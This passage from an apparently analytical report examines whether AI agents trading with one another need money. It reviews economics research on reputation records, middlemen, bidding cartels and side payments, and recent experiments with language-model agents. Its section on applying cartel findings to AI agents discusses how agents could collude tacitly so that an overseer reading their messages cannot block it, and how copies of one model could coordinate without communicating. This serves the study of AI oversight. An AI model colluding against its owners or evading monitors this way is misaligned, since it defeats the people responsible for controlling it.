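*Money versus Memory II* (Araujo and Camargo, 2009) shows that quite a short record can suffice. If agents care enough about the future, each needs to know only what its current partner did in the last period and whether that partner had an opportunity to help. If the record lists only acts, money can do better, because an agent that refused to help looks the same as one that nobody asked. AI agents could log requests as well as favours, but the log would have to exclude fake requests, which an agent could send to make a rival look selfish.

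Delay in updating records is another weakness. In *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment*, Kocherlakota and Wallace (1996) model a group that has money and a public record that updates late. Until the update, an agent that has just cheated still looks reliable. Software can make the delay very short if all the agents write to the same record, but it can't shorten it as much if they work for different firms and have to pass on reports.

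People use records less well than the theory allows. In *Money is more than memory*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020) put people in anonymous groups of eight and paired them at random in each period. One member of each pair could help the other. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 6 points and raised the other's from 4 to 20. Some groups had four worthless tokens to pass around, some had a record that went up when a person gave help and down when they received it, and some had neither. In the last of five rounds, each at least 20 periods long, people helped 72% of the time with tokens, 60% with the record and 47% with neither.

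The difference seems to come from how each system treats freeloaders. Helping someone who had no tokens earned no token, and people in the token groups refused such partners 72% of the time. With the record, helping anyone improved the helper's balance, even if the other person was deep in debt. Generous people built up large credits while freeloaders ran up large deficits. Habit is unlikely to explain the difference, because in the first round the groups with tokens did worse than those with neither tokens nor a record.

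AI agents could avoid the problem with a simple rule, such as refusing to help anyone whose debt is above a limit. The rule would take one line of code, but somebody would have to write it or the agents would have to agree on it, and the agents would then have to enforce it against partners they might prefer to help. An agent could still escape the limit by returning under a new name, unless newcomers had to give before they received.

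### Middlemen

A middleman accepts goods it doesn't want because it knows who does. It could take B's data, trade it to A for compute, and give the compute to C in return for C's approval of B's work. A, B and C need to trust only the middleman, and don't even need to know of one another. The middleman has to hold stock, bear the loss when a buyer fails to appear, and know what everybody wants. A capable AI agent could handle the information, but it would also need spare resources of its own and permission to trade them. If the agents are colluding, the middleman also witnesses every deal.

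Middlemen may also bring money back. In *The Emergence of Economic Organization*, Howitt and Clower simulated an economy that starts with no trade. Each person makes one good, wants one other, and can trade only through shops. Each shop deals in two goods and has running costs that don't depend on how much it sells. People can deal with at most two shops, so they can either swap their good directly for the one they want, or swap it for a third good at one shop and trade that for the one they want at another.

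With 100 goods, direct swaps for everybody would take 4,950 shops, one for each pair of goods. If every shop traded the same good against one of the others, 99 shops would be enough, and each would have 99 times as many customers to cover its costs. In the simulations, almost every economy that developed a full market settled on a single good as its medium of exchange. An economy with a shop for every pair never appeared, even where it could have survived. The good chosen was often not the cheapest to trade, because shops that dealt in an already popular good attracted more customers.

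The main exceptions occurred when running a shop cost nothing. The result could therefore be less certain for AI agents, because a program that matches swaps may cost very little to run. If storing goods and checking their quality remain expensive, there would again be pressure to adopt a common medium of exchange.

Commercial barter exchanges, which arrange trade between businesses, have also tended to replace direct swaps with credit. *Barter, Liquidity and Market Segmentation* (Prendergast and Stole, 2001) reports that more than 500 operated in the United States around 2000, with some 300,000 firms as active traders. Members traded things like hotel rooms, printing and vehicle maintenance. With so few members to choose from in each exchange, firms seldom found a double coincidence of wants. The exchanges therefore typically issued their own currency, known as scrip, and charged 10 to 15%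 per transaction. A firm that sold for scrip was lending to the membership as a whole, because it could spend the scrip only on what other members offered.

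## Human cartels: collusion with and without side payments

Firms that secretly rig bids have no service to track what they owe each other, as members of a commercial barter exchange do, and any money they pay each other may become evidence in court. Some cartels therefore collude without side payments. They are probably the closest human counterpart to colluding AI agents that have no token, although these firms could pay each other if they accepted the risk.

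### A single auction

In *Bidding rings*, McAfee and McMillan (1992) compared strong cartels, whose members can pay each other and keep newcomers out, with weak cartels, whose members cannot pay each other.

Suppose three dealers want the same painting, which is worth $90 to the first, $60 to the second and $30 to the third. The seller has set no minimum price. If they compete, the first dealer wins at about $60 and gains $30. If they collude and can pay each other, the first dealer buys the painting for next to nothing, which leaves $90 to share. If they collude but can't pay each other, they all make the same tiny bid and the seller picks one of them at random, so the winner gains $60 on average.

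The weak cartel would do better if it always let the first dealer win. But each dealer knows only what the painting is worth to themselves, and when winning costs nothing, each will claim to want it most. The cartel could test these claims by requiring higher bids, but the extra money would go to the seller. McAfee and McMillan concluded that a weak cartel can do no better than submit identical bids. Hendricks, McAfee and Williams (2014) report in their survey, *Auctions and Bid Rigging*, that this result holds for a large class of value distributions.

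A strong cartel can hold its own auction first. The winner gets the right to buy the painting and splits its bid equally among the losers. If each dealer's value is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, all three bidding half their value is an equilibrium. The first dealer bids $45, pays $22.50 to each of the others and keeps $45. Claiming to want the painting now costs money, so the highest bidder is the dealer who values it most, and the money stays in the cartel.

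The same comparison works for any number of bidders. If n bidders have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the highest value averages n/(n + 1) and the second highest averages (n − 1)/(n + 1). A cartel with side payments gets the highest value, a cartel without them gets 1/2 on average, and competing bidders get the gap between the top two values, which averages 1/(n + 1).

| Bidders | Joint gain under competition | Colluding without payments | Colluding with payments |
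| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| n | 1/(n + 1) | 1/2 | n/(n + 1) |

Collusion with payments adds (n − 1)/(n + 1) to what the dealers would get by competing, and collusion without payments adds exactly half as much. The ratio between the two gains would differ with other distributions. For instance, if the painting were worth the same to all the dealers, it wouldn't matter who won, and they would lose nothing by colluding without payments.

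Payments also affect who wants to join. A cartel that pays its losers attracts people who don't want the painting, only a share of the money, so a strong cartel needs to keep newcomers out. A weak cartel has nothing to offer these people because it makes no payments. This gives some support to the claim that barter slows the spread of collusion, since agents that gain nothing directly from a scheme have no reason to take part.

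Side payments don't stop cartel members from cheating. Any member of a weak cartel can bid slightly more than the agreed amount and be certain to win. In a strong cartel, the losers of the private auction can do the same. Hendricks and colleagues cite a proof by Lopomo, Marx and Sun that a cartel that can enforce payments but can't control its members' bids may do no better than competing bidders in a single sealed-bid auction where the winner pays its own bid. Identical bids are also easy to spot, and they became much less common after the US Federal Trade Commission prosecuted many cases of identical bidding in the mid-twentieth century.

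### Paying with future business

Bidders who expect to meet again can repay a favour by letting the other bidder win a later auction. Simply taking turns earns the cartel no more than identical bids do, because the member whose turn it is may not be the one who wants the item most. To earn more, the cartel must penalise false claims about how much a member wants an item, without using money.

Athey and Bagwell (1999), in *Optimal Collusion with Private Information*, showed how two firms that sell the same product can collude without side payments. Each firm's cost changes from one period to the next, and only that firm knows its own cost. The high-cost firm lets the other make the sale, and in return gets a larger share of the market later. It gets this larger share in periods when their costs are equal, because which firm sells then doesn't affect their joint profit.

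Suppose buyers will pay up to 10, and each firm's cost is either 2 or 6 with equal probability. If the firms split the sales evenly when they claim the same cost, a high-cost firm gains 2 on average by falsely claiming a low cost. The firms can deter this with a rule that whenever their claims differ, the firm that makes the sale gives up its share of all ties for the next two periods. Costs are equal half the time, so giving up those sales costs a firm an average of 1.5 per period. A false claim therefore costs 3 in later business, more than the 2 it gains. A low-cost firm has no reason to lie either, because it would lose 4 straight away by claiming a high cost. Together the firms earn 7 per period, compared with 6 if they took turns and 2 if they competed.

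This calculation gives future profit the same weight as present profit. Under the two-period rule, a firm that valued next period's profit at less than about three quarters of this period's would lie anyway. Athey and Bagwell prove that sufficiently patient firms can earn as much as a perfectly run cartel if costs take only a limited number of levels.

The firms in that model tell each other their costs, whereas the bidders in *Tacit collusion in repeated auctions* (Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn, 2004) never communicate and learn only who won each auction, not what anyone bid. As Hendricks and colleagues describe them, the best schemes give bidders who have won more often a lower chance of winning later, and may shut them out for a while, so the history of wins serves as a rough ledger. The cartel does better than it would by taking turns but cannot capture the full gain from collusion, though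 the shortfall shrinks as the number of members grows.

Olszewski and Safronov study a more explicit running count in *Efficient Cooperation in Simple Strategies*. Two players share a fixed number of imaginary chips. A player who receives a favour gives the other a chip, and a player with no chips gets no more favours until it has done one. The chips are a two-player version of the imaginary balances in Kocherlakota's proof, adapted to a case where only the potential giver knows whether it could have helped.

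In their simplest model, each player is equally likely to be the next to have something to give, so in the long run a player is equally likely to hold any possible number of chips. A player misses out on favours only when it holds none. With ten chips in total, a player can hold anywhere from 0 to 10, so one favour in 11 goes undone. With two chips, one in three goes undone.

With more chips in play, fewer worthwhile favours go undone, but players must be more patient. Suppose a favour costs the giver $1 and is worth $2 to the receiver. With ten chips in play, the formula implies that a first chip is worth about $1.91 to a very patient player. The tenth is worth only $1.09, barely more than the $1 it costs to earn. Players who care a little less about the future would stop doing favours before earning a tenth chip.

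The table compares what each model assumes.

| Model | Patience | Communication | What members see | Gain without side payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McAfee and McMillan | Irrelevant, as there is only one auction | Before the auction | Members are assumed to follow the agreement | Half the full gain, if values are uniform |
| Athey and Bagwell | High | Firms report their costs | Prices but not costs | Full |
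| Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn | High | None | The winner but not the bids | Between taking turns and full |
| Olszewski and Safronov, auction version | Very high | Bidders report their values | The winner but not the bids | Close to full |

Chips work best in narrow conditions. Olszewski and Safronov assume two players in the same position, each with only two possible levels of cost or value. If several players benefit from one favour, it isn't clear which of them should hand over the chip. Their scheme for larger groups is more complicated.

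When many contracts are on offer, a cartel can avoid most of the loss from having no side payments without waiting for future auctions. *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) describes a scheme in which members rank the contracts and each contract goes to whoever ranked it highest, with a coin toss to settle ties. A member can't exaggerate its interest in one contract without moving another down its list, so it has a reason to rank them honestly.

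With two members, two contracts and values again uniform between 0 and 1, a contract under this scheme is worth 0.58 on average to the member that gets it. Choosing at random would give 0.50, and always choosing the member that values it most would give 0.67. Ranking therefore recovers half of the value lost without side payments, even with only two contracts. Pesendorfer proved that the loss per contract shrinks towards zero as the number of contracts grows, assuming that a member's costs on different contracts are independent. If one member is equally well placed to do every job, its ranking carries no information, and the cartel is back to choosing at random.

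People may not find such schemes in practice. In Agranov and Yariv's laboratory auctions (*Collusion through Communication in Auctions*), letting bidders talk lowered prices only a little. When bidders could also transfer money, over 70% of auctions ended at about the minimum price. Repeated auctions produced less collusion. AI agents may find a working scheme more easily than people do, because they could have read the literature on chips and rankings.

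### Which groups hold together

A cartel can be profitable overall and still break up because some members do badly out of it. Whether this happens depends partly on whether utility is transferable, meaning that members can divide their total gain however they like. Money makes this roughly possible. When utility is non-transferable, each member is left with whatever gain or loss the collusion itself brings it.

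Suppose A, B and C pool their resources, and the joint plan is worth 10 to A but only 1 each to B and C. If B and C left, they could make 3 each. With side payments, A can give each of them 3, so everyone gets 4 and nobody wants to leave. Without side payments, B and C leave and the total gain falls from 12 to 6, as the pooling claim predicts.

Side payments can also break up a group. Suppose a joint plan is worth 3 to each of three agents. Any two of them could make 8 by leaving, but one of the two would get all of it. Without side payments, the other has no reason to leave, so the group of three holds together. With side payments, any two can leave and take 4 each. No division of the original 9 can prevent this, because some pair will always have 6 or less between them. So a token helps a large group keep its members, but also helps smaller groups break away. Barter splits coalitions only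 where the benefits of staying are shared more unevenly than the benefits of leaving.

Side payments can help hold a bidding cartel together, but they can also prevent one from forming. Hendricks and colleagues report a result by Mailath and Zemsky that, in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a cartel with side payments can always divide its gains so that no subgroup would do better alone. But when the item is worth the same to everyone and nobody knows its value, as with an oil tract, a bidder with encouraging private information may refuse to join because it expects to pay the other members more than it would save on the price.

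Favours between people also have to be enforced. *Social Capital and Social Quilts* (Jackson, Rodriguez-Barraquer and Tan, 2012) models a society in which any two people deal with each other too rarely to do favours just to preserve their own relationship. They do favours because they would lose several relationships at once if they refused.

Suppose A gives up 5 by doing a favour, and each relationship is worth 3 to A in future favours. If B were A's only partner, A would refuse B a favour, since it would lose only 3 by refusing. But if C would also leave, A would lose 6 by refusing, so it does the favour. C's threat to leave is believable because, once B has gone, A has only one relationship to lose and can no longer be trusted to help C.

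This is why stable networks consist of small, closely linked groups. If ten agents stood in a circle, each with two partners, one refusal would leave two agents with a single partner each, and the collapse would spread around the whole circle. If the agents were linked in triangles, the collapse would stop at the triangle where it began. Jackson and colleagues show that any two people who exchange favours must have a friend in common if the network is to limit the damage in this way and rely only on punishments people would actually carry out. When everyone is in the same position, the network is a "social quilt" of fully connected groups, joined to one another like the branches of a tree.

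In data from 75 villages in rural India, they found high levels of this pattern, which they call support. The finding fits the theory, but people also meet through friends and relatives, which would produce some shared friends anyway. Chandrasekhar, Kinnan and Larreguy come closer to testing the cause in *Social Networks as Contract Enforcement*. In 34 Indian villages, they randomly assigned partners for high-stakes games and randomised whether anyone enforced the players' agreements. Socially close pairs cooperated even without enforcement, but distant pairs did not.

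The theory suggests that groups of AI agents trading favours without an outside enforcer would stay small, even if the agents could easily find partners. But the groups can overlap, so a favour network could still connect a large population. A shared record of favours, as in Kocherlakota's model, would also weaken the argument that groups would stay small, because strangers could help punish agents who don't return favours.

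### The school-milk cartels

Dairies in Florida and Texas rigged bids for school milk contracts. Bidders had to sign a statement that they had not agreed to rig bids and would neither give nor receive side payments. Ten firms in Florida and seven in Texas later pleaded guilty. Pesendorfer compared the two cartels using contracts from 1980 to 1991.

A Florida indictment accused the dairies of compensating a fellow conspirator for submitting rigged bids. Pesendorfer found no legal evidence of side payments in Texas, where the firms seem to have divided the market instead.

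| | Florida | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal evidence of side payments | Yes | None found |
| Average contracts per year | 239 | 136 |
| Contracts won by the previous supplier | 41% | 79% |
| Variation in members' shares of contracts | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Variation in members' shares of revenue | 1.75 | 0.30 |
| Fines | About $15 million | About $8 million |

The variation figures measure how much each firm's market share varied around its own average over the years, on a logarithmic scale. Theory predicts the difference, because a cartel without payments has to give each member a steady share to keep it satisfied, while a cartel with payments can pay a member that wins very little. One Florida firm won 33% of the contracts in 1982 and 1% in 1983. In Texas, the share of the most successful firm rose gradually from 15% in 1981 to 27% in 1990.

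The Texas firms traded contracts for other contracts. Each year they lost about a fifth of the districts they had been supplying, mostly to other cartel members, and a firm that lost one district typically gained another that year. In 1985, for example, one firm gained four contracts and lost three, while another gained one and lost one. These swaps may have moved contracts to the dairies that could fill them most cheaply.

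Pesendorfer checked several other explanations for the steady shares in Texas. A lack of local rivals did not explain them, since the average county had nearly six bidders. The large swings in Florida also did not come from firms having good and bad years across all their contracts at once.

It is harder to tell how much the Texas cartel lost by not using side payments. Winning bids averaged 13.6 cents per half pint in Texas and 13.1 cents in Florida, but the dairies' costs differed too much for a fair comparison. Raw milk cost about 18% more in Florida, while deliveries in Texas travelled about four times as far. In both states, the cartel's bids were consistent with it picking low-cost members to win, though its members may have had lower costs than outsiders to begin with.

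The Texas cartel lasted, however. The indictments date it from at least 1975, and it held between 73% and 80% of the contracts in every year from 1981 to 1990. This counts against the idea that a group needs side payments to sustain collusion. But conditions favoured the cartel. There were over 100 contracts a year and a few large firms, and school boards announced every bid, so members could catch a cheat the same day. Court records also wouldn't include groups that failed to collude because they couldn't pay each other.

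### Settling accounts in lysine and citric acid

Some cartels make payments through ordinary trade. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes how the five main producers of lysine, an additive for animal feed, colluded in the early 1990s. They agreed on prices and gave each firm a sales quota. The 1992 quotas ranged from 73,500 tons worldwide for Ajinomoto to 6,000 for Cheil. Every month the firms reported their sales to an Ajinomoto employee, who put the figures in a spreadsheet for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less.

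A citric acid cartel used almost the same system from 1991 to 1995. Its members collected sales figures every month and had Swiss auditors check them. At a meeting in November 1991, they decided that one company, Haarmann and Reimer, had to buy 7,000 tons from another, Archer Daniels Midland. Production stayed very close to the plan.

These purchases gave members a reason not to undercut one another. A firm that cut its price would sell more, but would then have to compensate the others for exceeding its quota. But firms could hide sales. Ajinomoto concealed 3,500 tons from the lysine cartel's auditors, and Cheil told the European Commission that it had given the other members misleading figures.

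If the cartel knew exactly how much the whole market had bought, it could detect hidden sales because reported sales would fall short of that total, though it wouldn't know who was responsible. Harrington and Skrzypacz prove that firms can have reason to report honestly even when the total is unknown, provided demand doesn't vary too much. The lysine cartel survived despite some false reports, so it evidently didn't need complete honesty.

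Earlier cartels had been more open about payment. Under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country that exceeded its quota paid $4 per excess ton into a common fund, and one that fell short received $2 per missing ton. The lysine and citric acid producers could presumably have used a similar scheme in secret, but a purchase between two chemical companies was easier to explain than a payment with nothing sold in return.

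The settlements show that a group can adjust its members' gains by trading the product it already sells, although they were not barter, since firms paid for what they bought. Every member of the lysine cartel held lysine and could sell it, which is close to Feldman's condition for pairwise trade to achieve everything that trade in a larger group could. AI agents that all hold compute might even out their gains in the same way. An agent that took more than its share of paid work could buy processor time it didn't need from the others or, if it had no money, pass some of the work to them.

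### From firms to AI agents

Human cartels often avoid side payments because they fear detection. Pesendorfer points out that payments raise the risk of prosecution, so a cartel with many contracts to divide may do better without them. AI agents face the same choice only if someone can see their transfers and would recognise a bribe. Otherwise, they have less reason than firms to give up payments when a token is available. Their messages could carry a greater risk of detection, because the schemes that come closest to the full gains from collusion without money require members to tell each other their costs or values. An overseer that reads every message can block those schemes, but not the ones in Skrzypacz and Hopenhayn's model, where bidders observe only who wins.

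The penalties differ too. Courts sentenced 14 people in the Florida milk cases to a total of 7.3 years in prison. An AI agent cannot go to prison, and whether the threat of being shut down or retrained would deter it depends on what its training has led it to aim for. Its owner may be liable, but liability can't deter an owner who doesn't know about the collusion. An owner can, however, set stricter rules than the law does. Hendricks and colleagues note that tacit collusion, in which firms coordinate without communicating, is not illegal, but a company can still forbid its agents to do it.

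The cartels in these records had between five and ten members. One employee could keep the lysine cartel's accounts in a spreadsheet, and software could easily do the same for thousands of agents. That removes a practical limit on size, though members would still have to report honestly and punish cheats. They would also have to last long enough to be repaid. Dairies could accept a smaller share one year because they expected to bid again the next. An agent that exists for only one task could be repaid this way only through its owner or a later agent with the same goals.

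Copies of one model have no close parallel among firms, because they are so alike even when they faithfully serve rival owners. Copies with the same tools would probably do a given job about equally well, so choosing the winner at random would waste little, and they would lose less from the lack of side payments than McAfee and McMillan's bidders did. They might also arrive at the same scheme without discussing it, because each can expect the others to reason as it does. Withholding a token would therefore probably be a weak safeguard against collusion among copies. It should matter more between different kinds of agents with different skills, because they lose more when the wrong one gets the job and may find it harder to predict what the others will do.

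## Experiments in which AI agents trade with and without money

A program can find trade rings almost instantly, and a group with a good record of favours can manage without money. Experiments are needed to show whether AI agents do either when left to trade. Alex Imas and Rohit Krishnan report the closest test of the pooling claim in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?* Each agent in their trial runs on a language model, starts with one good and wants another. It takes one action per round and succeeds if it gets the good it wanted.

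Imas and Krishnan tried four sets of rules.

| Rules | Common medium | Central hub | Visible prices | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barter | No | No | No | Worked in small groups, under 50% success by 8 to 12 agents |
| Central planner | No | Yes | No | Slightly better than barter |
| IOUs | None emerged | No | No | Some trade, but it did not scale |
| Exchange with money | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% success |

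Under barter, agents negotiated in pairs and lacked an overview, which the planner in the second version was supposed to provide. In the third version, agents could write each other IOUs, and in the last they posted bids and offers on an exchange where everyone could see the outcomes. Trade on the exchange was much faster, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

Agents that bartered left useful trades undone, and the shortfall grew with group size, as the pooling claim predicts. But the exchange introduced a hub and public prices along with the money, so the trial can't show that a token alone would remove the shortfall.

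### How much of the failure came from barter itself?

Every agent on the exchange got the good it wanted. If there was one unit of each good, and wants followed the same pattern under all four sets of rules, then exactly one agent wanted each good. In that case, all the agents could also have succeeded by barter, provided some of them accepted goods they didn't want.

Suppose eight agents form a ring in which agent 1 wants agent 2's good, agent 2 wants agent 3's, and so on to agent 8, which wants agent 1's. No two agents want each other's goods. But agent 2 could still trade its good for good 1 and then offer good 1 to agent 3, which could offer it to agent 4, and so on. Good 1 would serve as money, reaching agent 8 after seven swaps and leaving every agent with the good it wanted.

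A planner could do the same job faster, because several pairs can swap at once:

- First, agent 1 swaps with 7, 2 with 6, and 3 with 5.
- Then 1 swaps with 6, 2 with 5, 3 with 4, and 7 with 8.

All eight agents now have the right good, and two stages are enough for a ring of any length. But nobody gains from the first stage, in which six agents trade their goods for ones they have no use for, trusting that the second stage will follow.

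The planner's poor results are the most puzzling part of the trial, because a planner that knows every want can easily find the rings. Either this one didn't work them out or the agents didn't carry out its plan. Neither failure comes from a lack of money, but money may have made both easier to avoid, since an agent on the exchange could buy and sell without understanding anyone else's position.

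Imas and Krishnan blame complexity. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents, and they suggest that negotiations among several parties could grow as fast as n factorial. Twelve agents form 66 pairs and can be ordered in about 479 million ways. But the larger figure matters only if every ordering has to be tried, and finding rings doesn't require that.

Message volume isn't a convincing explanation either, at least in small groups. In a run with eight agents, the exchange handled 46 messages, receiving 23 and sending 23. One message in each direction between every pair would have come to 56, only 10 more. If the load per agent stayed the same, 100 agents would send and receive about 575 messages through the exchange, compared with 9,900 between pairs, but barter was already failing in much smaller groups.

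It is harder to explain why the IOUs didn't become money. An IOU for good 1 could have travelled round the ring in place of the good itself, and agent 8 could have cashed it in at the end. Imas and Krishnan found that the models even recognised in conversation that using IOUs this way was the smart thing to do. One possible reason is that, as in Kiyotaki and Wright's model, nobody accepts money that they expect others to refuse. Another is that an agent could issue an IOU for its good and then trade the good away before anyone claimed it.

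In DeepMind's *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned by trial and error to produce apples and bananas and trade them with others nearby. With only two goods, an agent that had apples and wanted bananas only needed to meet one that had bananas and wanted apples. The trading system also exchanged the goods for them, so they didn't have to learn to prevent theft. The researchers thought it would be "a significant milestone" if such agents came to treat one good as the standard for pricing others. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about money, but those in Imas and Krishnan's trial still did not create any.

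Two more versions of the trial would help to separate the effect of money from that of the exchange. In one, agents would pay each other in tokens without an exchange. In the other, a hub would find the rings and carry out the swaps itself, without money. I expect the second would do well, because prices stayed fixed in the run with eight agents. If the goods also cost the same, holding money showed only that an agent had delivered one good and not yet taken another, which a hub could record just as easily.

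*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) also treats the two functions separately. It identifies allocation, or deciding who gets what, as the layer missing from the technical standards for commerce between agents.

### Swaps between agents whose wants match

Another way to isolate the effect of barter is to guarantee a double coincidence of wants and see how well agents swap. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models. Two copies of a model each held a stock of two resources, and each preferred the resource the other had plenty of. They had no money and could exchange up to eight messages. Each was told to maximise its own gain.

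In one version, an agent knew which resource its partner preferred. In another, it knew exactly how much each unit was worth to its partner. The table shows the average share of the greatest possible joint gain that four of the models achieved, over 90 sets of holdings and values.

| Model | Knows partner's ranking | Knows partner's exact values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
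| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The best models lost almost nothing by swapping, as long as they knew roughly what their partner wanted. Weaker models missed more than a quarter of the gains, even though a good swap was always available. Some of the failures in Imas and Krishnan's trial could likewise reflect poor trading rather than a shortage of matches.

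GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 did worse when they knew the exact values. An agent with this information can tell how much it can demand from its partner, and several models responded with counteroffers that raised their own gain but lowered the total. Such demands reduce the total gain under barter because an agent can get a bigger share only by changing which goods are traded.

Suppose agent 1 holds two units of X and agent 2 holds two units of Y. Each values a unit of its own resource at 1 and a unit of the other's at 3.

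| Deal | Agent 1's gain | Agent 2's gain | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One X for one Y | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Two X for two Y | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| One X for two Y | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Two X for two Y, and agent 2 pays 2 tokens | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Agent 1 does better by insisting on the third deal than by accepting the second, but one unit of X then stays with the agent that values it less. The side payment in the fourth deal lets agent 1 take a larger share without this waste, and even agent 2 prefers this deal to the third. The values are invented, but the total gains from the first three deals match the pattern in a negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5, where the same deals achieved 50%, 100% and 75% of the possible gain.

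Money doesn't stop agents from bargaining too hard, however. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price and couldn't revise it. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 64.1% of the possible gains when they knew everyone's exact values and costs, compared with 94.6% when they knew only the rankings. Grok 4.7 fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Buyers offered too little and sellers asked too much, so trades that would have benefited both sides fell through, whereas hard bargaining in barter mostly distorted the deals.

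Swapping also became harder with more kinds of goods. With ten resources, GPT-5.1 achieved 63.8% of the possible gains when it knew only its partner's ranking and 80.4% when it knew the exact values. These figures come only from markets where the second agent had more room to push for a larger share, so they aren't strictly comparable with the table. Still, they suggest that two agents can struggle to find the best bundle to exchange even when each wants what the other has.

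Longer conversations mainly helped agents that began with little information. Raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased GPT-5.1 agents' gains by 30.6 percentage points when they knew only their own values, and by 2.8 points when they knew everything from the start. Erdogan and colleagues also tested a mediator that proposed the deal with the highest total gain, which both agents then had to accept. With exact values, it came close to the maximum total gain. The mediator worked as a hub without money, although it had to satisfy only two agents at a time and never had to arrange a ring.

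In the chip-trading game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, language models did about as well as the 216 human players. The models made cautious offers that other players seldom rejected, while people took more risks and paid more attention to fairness. Agents built on a statistical model of the other players gained more than either group, even though many of their offers were refused. A different model could therefore gain more by choosing better offers, without any change in the means of payment.

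### Trading on behalf of people

Agents in these games know exactly what each good is worth to them, but agents that trade for people must first find out what the goods are worth to those people. Anthropic has run two markets in which agents traded for its staff, one with money and one where the agents traded books.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded with money. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each person's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents negotiated without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. The average agent bought between two and three items and sold about as many. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

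No cash moved between agents during the trading. At the end, Anthropic paid each person the $100 plus whatever their agent had earned, minus whatever it had spent. In this report's terms, the agents had a ledger in dollars and a guarantee that Anthropic would settle the balances.

One deal shows what the traders might have missed without money. An agent looking for a bicycle offered up to $100 and said it could include some Halloween decorations and paintings. The owner of a folding bike settled for $65. In a barter market, the deal would have depended on whether that owner wanted the decorations or the paintings, one of which was on sale for about $10. Jevons's problem of the tailor's coat would also have come up, since nobody can trade part of a bicycle.

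Some exchanges didn't need payment. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and another employee's agent accepted after a long discussion. This supports the earlier inference that not every useful transfer needs a return, since agents can make gifts on behalf of people who want to give something away.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book they wanted to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then negotiated trades, aiming to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books so Anthropic could check how well the agent understood their taste.

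The agents ranked 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their people did. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, and found that the agents traded well. It attributed the market's shortfall mostly to gaps in what the agents knew about their people, rather than to how they traded.

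Money would probably have helped little with that, because an agent that doesn't know which of two books the person it trades for prefers can't tell how much to bid for either. The problem may be smaller when agents trade for their own tasks, because an agent can usually tell when it needs a certain dataset or another hour of compute.

In both markets, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions people gave. In Project Deal, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 completed about two more deals each than those on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Requests to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. In Project Swap, Anthropic reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions and found the same.

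Comparing the two markets can't isolate the effect of money, because they also differed in the goods, the number of items per person and much else. But both show that AI agents can trade in markets with dozens of participants when someone else sets up the market and makes sure people hand over the goods.

### Agents that have to earn their keep

All these experiments gave agents something to trade and told them to trade it. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, instead studied what agents do when nobody suggests a strategy. They built small worlds in which six identical agents depend on a resource called energy. Each agent starts with 38 units, uses 3 per day to keep running and 0.08 each time it calls its model, and drops out permanently when it runs out. An agent that did nothing would last 12 days of a possible 25.

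Agents can earn energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, and an automatic checker verifies their solutions. Three puzzles are available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, so there are never enough for all six agents. The agents can also send messages, hold elections and give each other energy. Half of the 24 worlds used GPT models and half used DeepSeek models.

The main comparison involved 12 worlds. In six, the winner of each election decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, the winner had no power, and the system assigned the puzzles at random. The remaining 12 worlds kept the elected allocator, but one group left out the instruction to survive, another replaced political words with neutral ones, and the third made energy symbolic, so that running out had no effect.

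| Worlds | Number | Energy transfers | Loans | Promises of task access | Votes traded for access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winner assigns tasks | 6 | 52 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Winner has no power | 6 | 34 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No instruction to survive | 4 | 46 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Neutral words | 4 | 47 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Symbolic energy | 4 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 5 |

Zhang and Shang also ran one world with no puzzles to solve. Its agents sent 83 messages and chose leaders who drew on a public supply of energy, but they never gave each other any. A single world is weak evidence, and these agents had little to gain from exchange because they held only one kind of resource and still had some left when a separate limit on model calls ended the run. That probably explains the lack of transfers better than unwillingness to trade does.

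In the 12 main worlds, agents made 86 transfers, averaging about 1.6 units, or half a day's running cost. The transfers totaled 135 units, compared with 944 earned from puzzles. Many were emergency help. In 34 cases, the recipient couldn't have paid the next day's charge without help, and 32 of those transfers were enough to cover it. Two worlds had no transfers, even though their agents had the same tools.

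Energy in these worlds resembles compute. Every agent holds it, uses it and can pass it on, which is close to the condition under which Feldman showed money is unnecessary. The agents occasionally used it for loans. Zhang and Shang counted 20 loans across all 24 worlds, under a strict definition that required a recorded repayment within a day.

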